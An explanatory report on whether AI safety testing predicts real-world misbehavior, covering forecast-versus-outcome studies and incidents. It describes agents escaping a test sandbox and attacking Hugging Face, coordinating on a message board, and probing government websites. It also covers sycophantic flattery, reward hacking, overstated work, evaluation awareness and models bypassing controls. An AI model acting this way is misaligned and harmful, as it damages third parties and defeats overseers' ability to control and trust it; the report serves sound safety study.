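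Invented facts were the most common of the 20 misbehaviors in GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's grader for them has a known problem with false alarms, according to the GPT-5.6 system card. For the dishonesty categories, graders rely on the model's written reasoning, so they may also miss lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

The conversations also leave out much of what people do with these models. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, and the coding tool Codex. The same exclusions applied before and after release, so a close match between forecast and outcome is not evidence about the excluded traffic. Agents with access to a company's systems are presumably much more common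 in that traffic.

Even within ordinary chats, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, misbehavior at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Sampling risky conversations more often and reweighting the results could help, but only with failures that old conversations can trigger. If the new model has a tool that its predecessor lacked, the old conversations can't show how people will use it.

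The tracked categories also mostly cover everyday faults. Inventing facts, hiding uncertainty, overstating finished work and misreporting tool results accounted for about 72 percent of what the grader flagged in GPT-5.4. None of the 20 categories is sabotage or an attempt to disable oversight.

### Forecasts for coding agents

Models have more opportunity for serious misbehavior when OpenAI employees use them as coding agents. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 of these coding sessions using the simulated tools described earlier. When GPT-5.4 was run on its own past sessions, the rates of misbehavior were close to those in the original sessions.

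The simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4, almost always in minor ways. A monitor graded severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Both models reached level 3 in about one in 10,000 cases.

The simulation showed more level 3 actions for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that its monitoring of real internal use found increases "of similar magnitude". This comparison is valuable because it covers more serious acts than the ChatGPT study did. However, some of the replayed sessions came from employees' use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on an older model's traffic.

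Both the forecast and the check could miss new kinds of serious misbehavior. To test this, OpenAI took known level 3 cases and removed the description of each case's type of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95 percent of them at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. At the time, human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4.

In the latest of these simulations, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times and Sol 73 times, and neither reached level 4. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either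 model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the difference, but the models may have been aware without mentioning it.

Astra behaved very differently in a scenario designed to elicit misbehavior. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as attacking the suppliers of open-source software. The internet was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility, so the result may overstate how often it would do this in reality. Still, the rate of 34 in 54,218 on ordinary coding tasks would have predicted its behavior in these challenges very poorly.

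### Forecasts that nobody could check

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI could not validate them fairly because it had changed its simulation so much that the new measurements were not comparable with the old forecasts.

The GPT-5.5 card forecast 56 incidents of harassment per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.6 card forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet its comparison of the two models found no significant change in harassment. Most of the sixfold drop therefore presumably comes from a change in measurement rather than behavior.

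Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". A developer that improves its grader or simulator therefore has to keep the old version running long enough to score the old forecasts. GPT-5.5 has no such scorecard, which shows that producing one takes deliberate effort even at the company that proposed the idea.

Some evidence links other kinds of tests to later behavior. In an article on models that work for long periods, OpenAI reports that improving results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behavior in production. This is what we would expect if the tests were valid, but OpenAI was also rebuilding its monitoring and other safeguards, so it is hard to attribute the safer behavior to the tests alone.

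### What outsiders can do with public conversations

All of these comparisons come from OpenAI, and outside researchers can't repeat them without its private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public data could be used instead. They used five newer OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the rates of misaligned behavior with those in real use.

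The forecasts were worse but still informative. Their correlation with real rates was .65, and 95 percent of them were within a factor of about 11. In Williams and colleagues' version of the experiment, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also identified which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

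WildChat was least useful for predicting the misbehavior most closely tied to agents, such as false claims about tools or finished work. Errors in those categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. A grader looked for anything misaligned in each model's replies to 10,000 prompts. Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long scenarios to draw out deception, sabotage of oversight and other high-stakes misbehavior. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

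Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat ranking and Petri's overall score, but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Less reassuringly, Petri's overall score may depend heavily on ordinary faults such as making things up or complying too readily. A third possibility is that newer models do better on both measures simply because companies have improved several things at once, which would produce much of the agreement even if the two kinds of behavior were barely related. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's results for severe acts alone, preferably among models released at about the same time.

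## Incidents that testing did not prevent

OpenAI's comparisons of forecasts with outcomes mostly cover everyday faults. Most public evidence about more serious failures comes from incident reports, in which a developer, a victim or an outside researcher reconstructs what happened.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

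OpenAI had tested the update on fixed question sets covering math, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. The model did well on the question sets, and the users liked the new version. Some of the staff felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

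OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model too agreeable. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to do well in it. This is an inference, since OpenAI says only that the test lacked the right signals.

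### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) says it had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' maximum capability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended targets on its own under the conditions tested. The intrusion doesn't necessarily contradict that, because the prototype drove most of the activity.

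The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet, but they found a way onto it on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they got into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently while looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

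Hugging Face noticed the incident before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal data and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's first account credits its own security team with discovering the activity internally. OpenAI's later technical report shows that the alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and that OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

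There had been earlier signs. In May, agents in training had tried to get around limits on internet access and had left notes for one another. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI then found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route.

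The test itself was part of the cause. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and at least some of these were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

When OpenAI later reviewed the prototype's training, it found that the prototype had cheated and probed off-limits systems more often as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. These warning signs were in the training records, but OpenAI had mainly monitored its models' reasoning in employees' coding sessions. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

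### Agents looking up public information

The models that attacked Hugging Face had been given a hacking task, but agents with ordinary research tasks have apparently tried hacking too. Cable, Chiu and colleagues searched the records of a web security service and found three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, 2026). They link at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents and date its earliest clear signs to March 2026.

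A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described crude, failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. On June 17, agents sent the department's site more than 200,000 requests. The data they wanted matches a question in a public web-search benchmark about which of four states had the most school counselors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment. In the Canadian case, agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests, 13 of which contained attacks. Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

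The Department of Education said it had seen no impact on its services. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026), Canada had no indication that its systems were compromised. Cable and colleagues found no case of agents obtaining non-public information in the data for their second report. But Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reports that Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public government information without authorization.

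Outsiders could find these attempts only because the agents had sent requests through public services that keep records. Those records would not show an agent that contacted a website directly. Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had traded answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more such sites after that report.

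The public evidence doesn't show which tests these agents had already passed. The match with a benchmark question suggests that they were being trained or tested by a developer rather than used by customers.

### Cases from other developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem while testing several companies' models in July 2026. It reviewed 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

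Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent. But most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

A human maintainer stopped the most serious action. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that no automatic control did so. It also reports that AISI plans to limit internet access more tightly, use monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and check that its tasks can be solved.

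The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Techlore reports that Anthropic found its models had accessed three companies' systems during testing, and that two of the companies didn't know until Anthropic told them. Willison (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get around restrictions on a US government website during benchmark runs, though nobody has established that any succeeded.

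### Why testing didn't prevent them

A failure can get past testing because it is too rare to show up, because nobody tested for it, because the model changed after the tests, or because someone saw a warning and went ahead anyway. The four best-documented cases compare as follows:

| Incident | Too rare to show up | Not tested for | Changed after testing | Warning not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
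| GPT-4o update | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes |
| Government websites | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI's runs | No | Probably | Unknown | None reported |

The GPT-4o entry under "changed after testing" is "partly" because the model had been in use for almost a year before the update. OpenAI tested the update, but it expected the change to be subtle and reviewed general behavior less formally than recognized safety risks.

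It isn't clear that any of the four incidents involved behavior too rare for testing to find. If even 5 percent of the updated GPT-4o's replies were noticeably sycophantic, a check of 100 replies would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one sycophantic reply. Calculator hacking was also common enough to find before release. Xun and colleagues cite the Hugging Face and government website cases to show why rare behavior matters, but about 700 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents, possibly as many as a few percent, joined the attack on Hugging Face.

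One agent set up the main message board, and others found it and joined in, so those 700 agents didn't fail independently. A developer that tests one isolated agent at a time can't observe this kind of failure, however often it repeats the test. It also can't forecast the failure from near-failures if its tests lack the kind of input that causes it, in this case messages from other agents.

Published incidents probably overrepresent common failures, because people are more likely to notice and investigate a failure that affects many conversations or hundreds of agents than one that happens once in a billion uses. So we shouldn't conclude from these incidents that rarity is unimportant.

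### What incident reports can and can't show

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure is possible, and it can reveal a gap in testing that nobody had noticed. After the GPT-4o case, for example, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

Incident reports are much less useful for estimating risk because they usually lack a denominator. Cable and colleagues can count suspicious requests, but they can't know how many agents did similar research without attacking anything. Five hacking attempts in 10,000 research tasks would be alarming, while five in a billion would suggest that the agents nearly always behave well. The count also leaves out any misconduct that nobody detected.

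Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. OpenAI calls its decision to release the GPT-4o update "the wrong call", but the public record doesn't show how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers are uneasy about 80 percent of bad updates and 20 percent of good ones. Then only about one in six of the updates that made testers uneasy would be bad. Delaying all of them would still be worthwhile if releasing a bad update did more than about five times as much harm as a needless delay.

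Of these incidents, only the GPT-4o case clearly shows tests failing to predict how a model would behave with the public. The Hugging Face and AISI incidents happened during testing, and the attempts on government websites may have as well. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into off-limits systems fell by a factor of more than 100. If a few percent of agents misbehaved without those instructions and software, a hundredfold reduction would leave a few in 10,000. That rate could still mean many incidents in a widely used product, though few customers give agents impossible hacking tasks.

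Incident reports leave out the failures that testing prevented. If a developer's tests caught 19 of every 20 serious flaws, the public might hear only about the flaws the tests missed.

### Problems found before release

Some of the failures that testing prevented are documented. Apollo Research, an outside safety organization, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often in test scenarios. According to Anthropic's system card, much of the problem came from the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which Anthropic reduced before releasing the model in May 2025. Anthropic's changes to the training of Mythos Preview are another example.

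Trial use inside a company can also reveal problems. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had temporarily paused access to an internal model that had bypassed internal controls. This model was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI disclosed its part the next day, and its actions were less serious.

OpenAI learned of a dangerous tendency in the prototype from the Hugging Face incident, before any customer used it. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. This didn't delay a planned product, because the prototype wasn't meant for release. The incident did harm another company, and better containment would have let OpenAI learn much the same thing without that harm.

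A *reward hack* is a way of earning a reward in training without doing the task as intended. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it gives no count and can't patch the ones it hasn't noticed.

Successes like these are hard to weigh against the incidents. Nobody can know how much harm the early version of Claude Opus 4 would have done, and companies have more reason to publicize problems they fixed than problems they missed. Fixing what a test reveals may also leave the underlying tendency in place. When OpenAI found in early July that agents had taken over an internal service, it blocked the route they had used but didn't change the models' tendency to look for other routes.
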